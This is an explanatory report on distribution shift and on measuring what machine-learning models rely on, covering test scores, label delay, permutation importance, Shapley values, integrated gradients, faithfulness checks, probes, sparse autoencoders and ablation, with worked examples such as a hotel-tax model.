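# Using knowledge of what a model relies on to detect distribution shift and decide whether to deploy it

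## Why a well-tested model can fail when conditions change

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train and test a machine-learning model and the data it receives in use. It is a common reason why models that did well in testing later make wrong predictions about shoppers, borrowers or patients. Even if the model stays the same, its answers can get worse because its inputs, or the right answers to them, have changed.

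One proposed remedy is to examine what a model relies on: the parts of its input, or the patterns inside it, that drive its output. People who know this can ask before release whether those inputs and patterns will keep carrying the same information, and can monitor after release whether they still do. The idea applies to ordinary predictive models in retail, banking and medicine and to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, though the methods differ a good deal.

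### What a test score measures

A predictive model is a function that developers fit to past records. Each record has inputs, written X (the size of an order, the age of a patient, the pixels of a scan), and a correct answer, written Y and called the label. Developers set some records aside before fitting the model, then run the model on them and count how often its answer matches the label. If it gets 9,500 out of 10,000 right, its score is 95 per cent, which estimates its true accuracy to within about half a percentage point.

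This "true rate" is the accuracy the model would have over unlimited further records from the same source, meaning the same hospital, scanners, years and mix of patients. Testing on a million records would shrink the margin to less than a twentieth of a point, but it still wouldn't measure the model's accuracy at a hospital that supplied none of those records.

Statisticians describe the source of a dataset by a joint distribution, P(X,Y), which gives the probability of every combination of input and answer. According to *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2025), the core assumption of machine learning is that training data and new data come from the same P(X,Y). Distribution shift occurs when that assumption fails.

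### Covariate shift and concept shift

A joint distribution splits into two factors:

P(X,Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X)

P(X) is how common each input is. P(Y|X) is how likely each answer is, given the input. Either factor can change.

Under covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, a courier firm might use a model to predict from distance and weather whether a parcel will arrive the same day. Winter brings more snowy days, but a ten-mile trip through snow takes as long as before. The model's accuracy can still fall. Suppose it is right about 98 per cent of parcels on dry days and 70 per cent on snowy days, and the firm handles the same number of parcels each day. If it snows on one day in ten, the model's overall accuracy is about 95 per cent. If it snows on half the days, accuracy is 84 per cent.

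Under concept shift, P(Y|X) changes. For example, if the firm lays off half its drivers, the same distance in the same weather takes longer. The right answers change even though the inputs may look exactly as they did before.

Real changes often mix the two, as the 2020 pandemic did for models of online shopping. Mougan and colleagues warn that separating them can be a significant challenge.

### Reliance, and models that no test can tell apart

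Reliance is the degree to which a model's output would change if someone changed or removed one of its input features. Two models can have identical test scores but rely on their input features to quite different degrees.

A city charges hotel guests a tax of 10 per night. A hotel wants a model that predicts each guest's tax from the number of nights, a, and the number of breakfasts, b. Every guest in the hotel's records ate breakfast every day, so a equals b in every record. Model A predicts 10a, and Model B predicts 10b.

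| Guest | Nights (a) | Breakfasts (b) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the records | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| In the records | 3 | 3 | 30 | 30 |
| After release | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Both models are perfect on the training records and on any records the hotel sets aside for testing, however many there are. Then a guest stays one night and skips breakfast. Model A correctly predicts 10, and model B predicts 0.

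Infinitely many models lie between these two. For any weight w from 0 to 1, the formula 10 × (wa + (1 − w)b) equals 10a whenever a and b are equal, so every choice of w earns a perfect test score and we can't infer w from the score. For the guest without breakfast, the prediction is 10w, which can be anything from 0 to 10.

Inspecting the model reveals w. A person can read it directly from formulas this short. If a model is too complicated to read, a person can hold a fixed, lower b by one and measure how far the output falls, which is 10(1 − w). This experiment needs no labels and no data from guests who skip breakfast.

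But it does not show which model is right. If the city taxed breakfasts instead of nights, the hotel's records would look the same and model B would be right. Choosing between the models requires knowing how the tax works. Because the city taxes nights, the number of breakfasts is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data for reasons that may not hold elsewhere.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2022; first circulated in 2020) named the general problem. It defines a pipeline as the full procedure developers follow to train and validate a predictor, and calls a pipeline underspecified when it can return many distinct predictors with equally strong test performance. The paper reports examples from computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and genomics. In one medical example,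 models that predict acute kidney injury from hospital records differed only in the random seed used in training. They scored alike but depended to different degrees on the time of day and on the pattern of laboratory tests that doctors ordered.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this failure from a mismatch between training data and the world. The hotel example shows the difference because its records are compatible with the sound model, but nothing in them leads the training procedure to choose it. A developer who reruns the same procedure with another random seed may get a model that works better or worse in the outside world and see no difference in the score.

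### Waiting for the labels

The alternative to inspecting a model is to deploy it and measure how often it is right. This works when the correct answers arrive promptly, but in many of the settings that matter most they arrive late. Label delay is the time between making a prediction and learning whether it was right. A bank learns that a card payment was fraudulent when the customer complains, days or weeks later. It takes months to learn that a loan was bad.

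One engineer interviewed for *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024) said that feedback took at least two weeks to arrive and sometimes never came. Another described spending two to three years building a system for labelling live data by hand. A third worked at an organisation that paid freelancers to label "20 or so" examples a day, which is enough to detect a collapse in performance but far too few to detect a decline of a few points.

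*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls the wait for true outcomes a blind period, and puts it at months to years for insurance claims and possibly years for clinical predictions. Regulated firms must also validate any replacement model before they use it, so a faulty one stays in service longer.

Some labels never arrive. A lender that refuses an applicant, for example, will not find out whether that person would have repaid. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes these missing labels from late ones. A delay unrelated to the model or the answer only makes the measured score out of date. But if the model's own decisions determine which labels arrive, the score is biased, and waiting longer will not correct it.

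During the blind period, a monitoring team can still check the model's inputs and outputs. Solozobov tested this kind of monitoring on about 590,000 card transactions from a public fraud dataset, adding artificial shifts and withholding the labels for 30 to 180 days. A combined set of indicators detected covariate shift and mixtures of shifts in every monitoring window, but missed concept shift whenever the input distribution stayed the same. Because the shifts were artificial, the perfect detection rate may overstate how well the method works on real ones. The failure to detect concept shift is more general, because an unchanged model gives the same outputs for the same inputs, even when the correct labels have changed. Fraudsters have an incentive to cause this kind of shift by making new kinds of theft look like ordinary shopping.

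Mougan and colleagues show that the same limit applies to attributions, which measure how much each feature contributed to a prediction. Shapley values, explained in the next section, are the best-known kind. Attributions, like the rest of the model's behaviour, do not change in a pure concept shift.

### What unlabelled data cannot settle

It is natural to hope that a cleverer calculation could recover the missing score from unlabelled data. Write Q for the new distribution and f(x) for the model's answer to input x. The accuracy in use is

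Σ Q(x) × Q(Y = f(x) | x), summed over all inputs x.

A model's accuracy under new conditions depends on how common each input now is and how often the model's answer to that input is now correct. Unlabelled data show the first, but measuring the second requires new labels, which nobody has. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is identifiable only if the old labelled data, the new inputs and some assumption about the shift together uniquely determine the new P(Y|X), the probability of each label given the input. Estimating accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best possible predictor for the new conditions, and no single estimation method works for every kind of shift.

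In an invented example, half the patients at a clinic have a certain illness. Of the ill patients, 90 per cent cough, compared with 30 per cent of the well ones. A simple model classifies patients as ill if they cough and well if they don't, and it is right 80 per cent of the time. Later, the share of patients who cough rises from 60 to 78 per cent, and the diagnoses are not yet available.

Perhaps people with coughs have become more willing to visit the clinic, and a coughing patient is as likely to be ill as before. This is covariate shift, and the model's accuracy has fallen to about 78 per cent. Or perhaps there is an outbreak, so more patients are ill, but ill patients are as likely to cough as before. Statisticians call this label shift, a change in how common each answer is, with the mix of inputs for each answer unchanged. In that case, accuracy has risen to 86 per cent. The clinic's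 unlabelled data are identical in both cases, so any formula that uses them to estimate accuracy correctly in one case will be wrong in the other. Garg and colleagues prove this using two bell curves instead of coughs.

Garg and colleagues studied how to grade an existing model, while an earlier paper, *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010), is about learning a new one. It examines what must be true for a learner to succeed in new conditions when it has labels only from the old ones. Covariate shift, the popular assumption that the correct answer for each input stays the same, turns out to offer little assurance. In one example, the inputs are closely spaced points on a line. The training data occupy every odd-numbered point and all have the answer 0, while the new data occupy every even-numbered point and all have the answer 1. The two sets of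 inputs are almost indistinguishable by the paper's distance measure. The covariate shift assumption also holds, but only because no point occurs in both sets, so none can have changed its answer. Yet the cut-off rule that best fits the old data is wrong on nearly all the new data. The example is contrived, but the hotel had a similar problem, because its records included no guest without breakfast and so did not show what such a guest would owe.

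Estimation can still be useful. Garg and colleagues propose a method called Average Thresholded Confidence. It sets a cut-off on the classifier's confidence in its answers so that the share of old examples below the cut-off equals the known error rate. The share of new examples below the same cut-off is the estimate of the new error rate. On standard image and text benchmarks, the method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones, but Garg and colleagues state that it must fail for some shifts.

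In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) adjust the model's confidence separately for each class, so that common healthy results do not mask a rare disease. Across six tasks and 6,572 test settings, they report estimation errors 43 per cent lower than the best previous methods on real-world classification, and over 50 per cent lower on segmentation (outlining objects such as lesions in an image). They deal mainly with changes in how images are acquired, such as a hospital using a different scanning protocol. A new protocol changes the image but not the disease, so there is decent reason to expect old knowledge to still apply. That reason is absent when the meaning of the inputs changes, and *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that methods of this family commonly assume that P(Y|X), the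 probability of each answer given the input, stays the same.

### What knowledge of reliance could add

The estimates therefore need assumptions that come from somewhere other than the unlabelled data. Ben-David and colleagues asked for assumptions that a domain expert could be expected to judge. An expert would struggle to judge whether P(Y|X) is unchanged when X has four hundred columns.

This report examines the proposal that knowing what a model relies on supplies some of the missing assumptions, or at least reduces them to ones people can check. If a model's output depends on only a few of its inputs, its accuracy depends only on how those few occur together with the right answer. Changes in the other inputs don't affect its predictions. Model A depends on the tax per night staying the same, which a hotel manager can look up. Model B also depends on guests continuing to eat breakfast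 every day, an assumption the same manager would reject.

Predicting failure from what a model relies on can go wrong in at least two ways. The account of what the model relies on may be mistaken or incomplete, since a large network may rely on thousands of things at once, many of which have no name. The expert's forecast may also be wrong, even if the account is right. If the city doubles the tax, model A fails too, and nobody could have foreseen that by inspecting model A.

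Such an assumption always concerns a particular use, and so does the conclusion drawn from it. Fitness for deployment is best understood as a claim that a given model will be accurate enough for a given task, with given people or records, as long as certain conditions hold. Model B is fit for a hotel that sells only rooms with breakfast, provided that every guest eats it, but it is unfit for the hotel next door. Nobody can check a claim that either model is "reliable" unless the claim names the hotel.

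Some years ago, Owen Shen suggested in The Gradient's *Interpretability in Machine Learning* that interpretability, the study of how models reach their outputs, could help people diagnose failures under distribution shift earlier by showing which features matter most. Shen also doubted whether explanations helped anyone in practice, citing a large Microsoft Research experiment in which people were worse at correcting a model's mistakes when they could see its workings, apparently because the extra information overwhelmed them.

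Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, expected interpretability to reveal how systems might fail, make audits possible and help ensure that systems in safety-critical settings work as intended. But they thought the insights from the methods then available were fallible, needed human supervision and applied to only a small subset of uses. One of their examples was a saliency map, a picture that marks the parts of an image that contributed most to a classification, which indicated that a network recognised a sailboat partly by the sea around it. This is useful to know if the model may later have to recognise a boat on a trailer, but Rudner and Toner noted that such maps do not help people see what might have led to a different outcome. They thought it unclear whether truly interpretable deep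 learning systems would ever be ready for use, and advised people to prefer simpler models, whose workings a person can follow, whenever possible.

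## Measuring which inputs a model relies on

The hotel's models are short enough to read, but a bank's fraud model may combine four hundred inputs through thousands of decision trees. Developers can use several standard methods to measure which inputs such a model relies on when the inputs have names, like the columns of a table, or positions, like the pixels of an image.

### Permutation importance

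The simplest method starts with a table of labelled records. An analyst shuffles the values in one column, so that each record receives some other record's value, and runs the unchanged model again. The importance of feature j is the resulting increase in error:

importance of j = average error with column j shuffled − average error with the original table

Suppose the hotel's records cover just two guests, one with one night and one breakfast and the other with three of each. If we shuffle the breakfast counts by swapping them, model A's predictions don't change, because it multiplies nights by 10. Model B now predicts a tax of 30 for the guest who owes 10, and 10 for the guest who owes 30.

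Permutation importance works on any model and takes about one extra pass through the records for each feature. It suits a first survey of a table with many features because it measures how much each one matters overall, but it does not explain individual predictions.

The weakness of shuffling a feature is that it can create records that could not exist. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column produces as many pregnant men as pregnant women, and the model must extrapolate for the pregnant men because it had no data on them. Hooker and Mentch also simulated data with ten features of known weights, five of which had a weight of 1. When two of those five had a correlation of 0.9, shuffling ranked the correlated pair above the other three in random forests (averages of many decision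 trees) and neural networks, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. The ranking stayed correct for linear regression.

The distortion can be very large. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, predicted Boston house prices using a linear regression that included interactions between pairs of features. With unrestricted shuffling, the share of land zoned for large plots ranked as the most important feature, with a score of about 220. They then predicted each feature from all the others and shuffled only the part left unexplained, using a rescaled version of the data that kept values within their original range. The score fell to 0.72. The scores of a random forest on the same data changed much less.

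But restricted shuffling can hide a model's reliance on a feature, which is what someone worried about distribution shift wants to find. In the hotel's records, nights determine breakfasts completely, so there is no unexplained part to shuffle, and both features score zero in both models. Unrestricted shuffling creates a guest with three nights and one breakfast, who is missing from the records but may well arrive next year. An impossible-looking record can be ignored only if it couldn't turn up in use, like that of a pregnant man.

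### Shapley values

To explain why a model blocked a particular payment, an analyst has to divide the model's output for that payment among the input features. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduce SHAP, which does this with a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players.

Write v(S) for the model's output when it has only the features in the set S. Starting with no features, reveal them one at a time and credit each with the change it makes. The credit usually depends on the order, so the Shapley value averages over all orders:

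φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summed over all sets S that leave out i

F is the set of all features, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

A made-up fraud score is f = 10a + 4b + 6ab, where a is 1 if the payment comes from a new device, b is 1 if the money is going abroad, and each is 0 otherwise. The baseline, the input that represents the absence of both features, is (0,0) and scores 0. The payment to explain is (1,1) and scores 20. The score is 10 with a alone and 4 with b alone.

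| Order | Credit to a | Credit to b |
|---|---|---|
| a first, then b | 10 | 10 |
| b first, then a | 16 | 4 |
| Average | 13 | 7 |

The formula gives the same result: φₐ = ½(10 − 0) + ½(20 − 4) = 13, and φ_b = ½(4 − 0) + ½(20 − 10) = 7. The two values sum to the prediction of 20. Each value is the feature's own term plus half of the 6 points that arise only when both features are present.

Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties. The attributions sum to the difference between the prediction and the baseline output. A missing feature has an attribution of zero. If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of the other features, its attribution does not fall.

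Calculating these attributions exactly can take a lot of computation, because n features have 2ⁿ possible sets, which is over a billion for 30 features. For a linear model with independent features, each attribution is the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its average. For other models, software samples some of the orders or sets. According to Google Cloud's *Feature attributions for classification and regression*, the guide to a commercial product that samples orders, increasing the number of samples can change the attributions dramatically.

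Attributions also depend on the baseline. If the fraud score's baseline were (1,0), an ordinary domestic payment from a new device, the same payment would get an attribution of 0 for a and 10 for b. These attributions explain why the score is 20 instead of 10, whereas the earlier ones explain why it is 20 instead of 0, so neither set is wrong.

Shapley values are a sensible choice for tables with a moderate number of columns when someone needs to explain individual decisions or track attributions over time.

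### Integrated gradients

An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, far too many to handle this way. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) proposed a method for neural networks that needs less computation. It uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as each input changes. Deep-learning software calculates the gradient quickly for all inputs at once.

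The gradient at the input itself can mislead. A network's output may rise steeply as an input grows and then level off, and on the level part the gradient is zero even though the input made all the difference. Integrated gradients therefore adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

For the fraud score, the line runs through the points (t,t). The gradient for a is 10 + 6t, which averages 13 as t goes from 0 to 1, and the gradient for b is 4 + 6t, which averages 7. These averages match the Shapley values, but the two methods do not always agree. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0,0) and input (1,3), integrated gradients credits x₁ with the whole output of 1, because x₁ is the smaller number along the whole line. Shapley values credit each feature with half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the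 choice between these answers somewhat subjective. They also argued that integrated gradients was the only method of its kind to satisfy certain axioms, but others found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports these counterexamples and proves uniqueness under other sets of axioms.

The method takes between 20 and 300 gradient calculations per prediction, however many pixels there are. It needs a model with usable gradients, which rules out decision trees. It also needs a baseline, which for images is often solid black. With a black baseline, a black pixel in the input always gets an attribution of zero because it does not differ from the baseline, even if the network uses that blackness to recognise a crow.

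### What takes the place of an absent feature

Most models cannot run with a column missing. To calculate v(S), the software has to put something in place of the features outside S, and this choice can change the result more than any other. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, set out the two main options:

- Independent filling-in (also called marginal or interventional): v(S) is the average output when the absent features take values from other records, regardless of the features present.
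- Conditional filling-in (also called observational): v(S) is the average output over records that match the features present.

The results are guaranteed to agree only when the features are independent of each other. The hotel example shows how much they can differ. Suppose half the guests stay one night and half stay three, and every guest has as many breakfasts as nights. The average tax is 20, and both models predict 30 for a guest with three nights and three breakfasts, so the difference of 10 has to be divided among the features.

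| Model and method | Nights | Breakfasts |
|---|---|---|
| A (10 × nights), independent | 10 | 0 |
| A (10 × nights), conditional | 5 | 5 |
| B (10 × breakfasts), independent | 0 | 10 |
| B (10 × breakfasts), conditional | 5 | 5 |

Under conditional filling-in, learning that a guest ate three breakfasts raises model A's expected output to 30, because every such guest stayed three nights. The method therefore gives breakfasts credit even though model A's formula doesn't include them. It also gives the two models identical attributions, so it cannot detect the difference between them that will matter when a guest skips breakfast.

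In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) found the same effect in real records. They trained a linear model on a health survey of 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, yet conditional Shapley values gave it credit because it correlates with inputs the model did use.

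Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on the purpose. In one test they ranked the features of loan applicants and set the top-ranked ones to their average values. The model's predicted risk of default fell much faster when the ranking came from independent filling-in, so that method is better for telling applicants what would change the bank's decision. In another test they simulated patients' responses to a drug that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional method found more of the 40 because it spread credit to correlated genes that a sparse model had left out. That makes it more useful to a biologist, who wants to learn about the genes rather than the model.

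Independent filling-in is the natural default for predicting what will happen when a correlation breaks, because reliance is a property of the model. But it creates the same impossible records as unrestricted shuffling. In the Boston data, where prices are in thousands of dollars, Borgonovo and colleagues found a house worth 8.8 for which the tax rate received a Shapley value of 448. One of the made-up inputs behind that figure had a predicted price of about −1,000. The regression does produce such predictions, but it will never be given those inputs in practice. Conditional filling-in avoids the problem but requires estimating how every set of features depends on the rest, which *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes as non-trivial.

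Analysts therefore need to know what a software package calculates, which they can't tell from its name alone. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values conditionally but approximate them by assuming that features are independent. If an analyst can calculate both the conditional and independence-based values, a large gap between them helps identify a feature that is statistically dependent on others, a dependence that may not last.

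### Models that people can read

All these difficulties arise because the model is too complicated to read, so one alternative is to train a model simple enough to read. An additive model has the form g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + …, so a person can inspect the whole model by plotting each feature's contribution as a curve. A rule list is a short sequence of if-then statements.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that people should use interpretable models for decisions like bail, parole and medical treatment. Rudin reasons that an explanation of a black box cannot be completely faithful, because if it were, it could replace the black box. An explanation that matches the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and it may use different features even when the outputs match. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple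 model to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict re-arrest, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race, which is a serious accusation. Rudin objects that although the fitted model used race, COMPAS may depend on it only through its correlation with age and criminal history.

Rudin's main example is a list of three rules that an algorithm called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida. The rules predict arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors. They predict no arrest for everyone else. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors and has similar rates of true and false positives on the same data. Its longer questionnaire also makes data-entry errors more likely. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries, more than half the forms will contain an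 error. Rudin suggests that lawmakers could ban black-box models from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists.

A common objection to readable models is that they are less accurate. Lundberg and Lee motivate SHAP by observing that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large modern datasets. Rudin calls the necessary trade-off between readability and accuracy a myth, at least for tables with meaningful columns. On a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent, while the ability to understand the results and fix the data led to significant improvements. The comparison with COMPAS is weaker evidence than it looks. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, so beating it is little evidence of how a rule list would compare with a good neural network, though Rudin also cites studies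 in which standard machine-learning methods did no better at predicting re-arrest.

The Boston data offer some support for both sides. The regression explained about 92 per cent of the variation in prices in the test data, compared with 85 per cent for the neural network and 80 per cent for the random forest. But it was the model that produced the absurd attributions, and with 13 features it has 78 possible pairwise interactions, so its formula can be hard to interpret even when written out.

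Rudin concedes that readable models take more expertise and computation to build, and that deep learning has large advantages in computer vision. Images and text also pose a more basic problem, because individual inputs such as pixels have no fixed meaning. A curve showing the effect of one pixel would be uninformative. Rudin proposes networks that compare each new case with past ones. Others divide the image into patches. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, presents a classifier designed to show which patches it used. No model as readable as a rule list can do the work of a large language model, so people have to inspect language models that they cannot read directly.

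### Checking that an attribution is faithful

An attribution is faithful if it matches what the model uses. Attribution methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Methods that disagree cannot all be faithful to the same notion of importance. There are three common ways to check whether a method is faithful.

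In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained image network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input. This destroys everything the network has learned, so a map of what it relies on should change completely. Maps of plain gradients did change, as did those from GradCAM, which highlights broad regions using the network's last convolutional layer. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a popular variant that discards negative gradients, hardly changed. They resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. With integrated gradients, the signs of the attributions were scrambled almost immediately, but a person looking at the map could still make out the bird in the photograph.

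The test still catches failures. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), one method's maps kept a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals after the last three layers of a network were randomised. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the test's results depend on the data, and that Guided Backpropagation passes when the task is designed to make the model pick out one object among several. Passing does not show that a method is sound either, because a method that turned the weights into meaningless noise would also pass. *GeoXplain* (2026), where every method tested on a weather model passed, describes the test as necessary but insufficient.

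*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced ROAR, a test of methods that rank pixels by their importance to a network. ROAR deletes the highest-ranked pixels from every image, trains a new network on the modified images, and measures the fall in accuracy. Without retraining, accuracy might fall merely because the modified images differ from those the network was trained on. Tests without retraining also depend on what replaces the deleted pixels, and *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that changing the replacement can change which method scores best.

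Retraining takes a lot of computation, since the benchmark trains five networks for every method and level of deletion. It also measures whether the data contain a substitute for the deleted feature, which is useful when choosing what to build but can be misleading about a model already in service. If the hotel deletes the breakfast column and retrains model B, the new model will use nights and score perfectly, although model B relied entirely on breakfasts. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), when integrated gradients chose which pixels to delete, accuracy on small photographs did not drop until 70 per cent of the pixels were gone. That might mean the ranking was poor, or that neighbouring pixels carried the same information. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that the test persistently favours blurry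 maps.

Researchers can test attribution methods on data they build themselves, because they can then know the correct attribution. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, used drawings of artificial birds made of six parts, such as beak, wings and tail. The true importance of the wings is the change in the network's output when the wings are removed. The training images include birds with missing parts, so a wingless bird is not an unusual input. They also built similar tests for tabular data and time series, evaluated nine widely used methods, and found significant limitations.

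In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs after adding a translucent watermark to 80 per cent of the dog pictures and 20 per cent of the cat pictures. The networks learned to rely on the watermark. They scored a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat 92 per cent of the time, but this fell to 79 per cent when the watermark was equally common on both animals. For comparison, Clark and colleagues trained other networks on pictures where the watermark was equally common on both, so that it carried no information about the animal.

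A faithful map should highlight the watermark much more for networks trained with it as a clue than for the others. Across five attribution methods, including integrated gradients and a gradient-based form of SHAP, the difference was small. Whether a test picture had a watermark explained 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in the importance given to that area, while whether the watermark had been a clue in training explained only 2 to 3 per cent. The maps responded mostly to bright, conspicuous shapes, and they gave the watermark high importance even for networks trained without watermarks.

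Clark and colleagues dropped the signs of the attributions before comparing them. In the 2018 test, the signs were the part of integrated gradients that changed when the weights were randomized, so signed attributions may carry more information than this comparison suggests. Still, a bright patch on a heat map is poor evidence that a network relies on that part of the image. Changing how often the watermark appeared on each animal exposed the shortcut immediately, but only because the researchers already knew to look for a watermark.

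A saliency map can also miss a shortcut when the feature the model relies on is absent from the image. In an experiment in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network learned to recognise sheep by an artificial patch added to the training images, and then often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. A saliency map of one of those mistakes could not highlight the patch, because the image did not contain it. The researchers found the shortcut by tracing the prediction back to the training images that had influenced it most.

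Results for tables are less discouraging, but *AGOP-IxG* (2026), which compares attribution methods on artificial tables with known answers, finds that none is best in every setting. It recommends choosing a method by its measured fidelity instead of its reputation. A team can measure fidelity by planting a feature in a copy of its data, retraining the model, and checking whether the method finds the feature.

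The same doubts apply when researchers use attributions to study a network's internals. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) scored 116 internal features (patterns of activity that stand for something recognisable) and altered each one to see how the output changed. For a simple linear classifier, the SHAP and integrated gradients scores had a correlation of about 0.26 with the size of the effect and almost none with its direction.

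## Finding the internal features a neural network relies on

Developers can calculate attributions for the words they give a large language model, but averaging the seventh word's attributions over thousands of prompts would reveal little because, unlike a column in a table, the seventh word has no fixed meaning. Single words also matter less than what the network computes from them together.

If a chatbot refuses to explain how to build a bomb, an attribution method would probably attribute the refusal mostly to the word "bomb". If the user puts "How many words are in the following text:" in front of the same request, every dangerous word is still there, but the right answer is now a number. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used this rewording to check whether a detector of harmful requests responded to the words or to the user's intent. If a network can tell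 the two requests apart, it must represent the distinction somewhere in its internal activity.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. Each layer of the model adds to the values of these numbers, and the final values determine how likely each possible next token is. Internal features are patterns in these numbers, such as one for a plural subject or a dangerous request. Researchers usually look for each feature as a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the numbers.

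### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that detects one property from a network's activity. The usual kind is linear:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

The x's are the activation values at one layer, and developers fit the weights w and b to labelled examples. A positive score means the property is present. To build a probe for harmful requests, Smith and colleagues ran 4,046 labelled prompts through Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open language models, and found that probing was most reliable at layer 20. Probing doesn't change the network, and running the probe takes almost no extra computation.

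A probe needs someone to name the property and supply the labels, so it cannot reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected. A high score shows only that the property can be read from the network's activity, and the network may not use it. For example, when a language model answers a question about tax, its activity may well encode the writer's likely nationality without that affecting the answer.

### Sparse autoencoders

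Researchers who do not know what to look for could start with the neurons, the units inside a network, but many neurons seem to respond to unrelated things. The standard explanation, called superposition, is that a network represents more features than it has neurons, so it stores them as overlapping directions.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate them. It rewrites the activity as a combination of a few features from a large set, which it learns without labels. It has an encoder and a decoder:

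encoder: z = σ(xW_enc + b_enc)

decoder: x̂ = zW_dec + b_dec

Here x is the activity, and z contains one number for each feature, showing how active that feature is. The function σ leaves most of those numbers at zero. Each row of W_dec is one feature's direction, and x̂ is the reconstructed activity. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used 64 times as many features as there were numbers in x. Training adjusts the weights and the b terms to minimise

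loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σ|zᵢ|

The first part penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises the total amount of feature activity, and λ sets how much that matters.

A small example shows why the penalty leads to few active features. Suppose the activity is (2, 2) and the set contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The autoencoder can reconstruct the activity by using 2 of the first direction and 2 of the second, for a total of 4, or by using about 2.83 of the third direction alone. Both reconstructions are accurate, but the one with a single feature has the smaller penalty.

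The result is a list of unnamed features. To name one, people or another language model read the passages in which it is most active and guess what they have in common. Nobody has a list of a network's true features to check the guesses against. The features also miss some of the network's activity, and in Marks and colleagues' autoencoders they failed to reconstruct 1 to 15 per cent of the variance.

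### Ablation and steering

Ablation measures reliance inside the network. Researchers run the network on an input, set one feature to zero or to its average, let the later layers finish their work, and compare the outputs:

effect = m(x, with the feature set to 0) − m(x)

Here x is the input text, and m is any number that summarises the output. In a test of grammar, m might be the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is".

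Ablation can distinguish a property that a network uses from one that can only be read from it. Suppose networks C and D both represent a biography with two numbers: p, which is 1 for nurses and −1 for professors, and g, which is 1 for women and −1 for men. C outputs 3p, D outputs 3g, and both predict "nurse" if the output is positive. A probe can read gender perfectly from either network. For a female nurse, both networks output 3. Ablating g by setting it to zero leaves C's output at 3 but reduces D's to 0, so only D relies on gender. If every nurse in the records is a woman and every professor is a man, C and D get the same test score.

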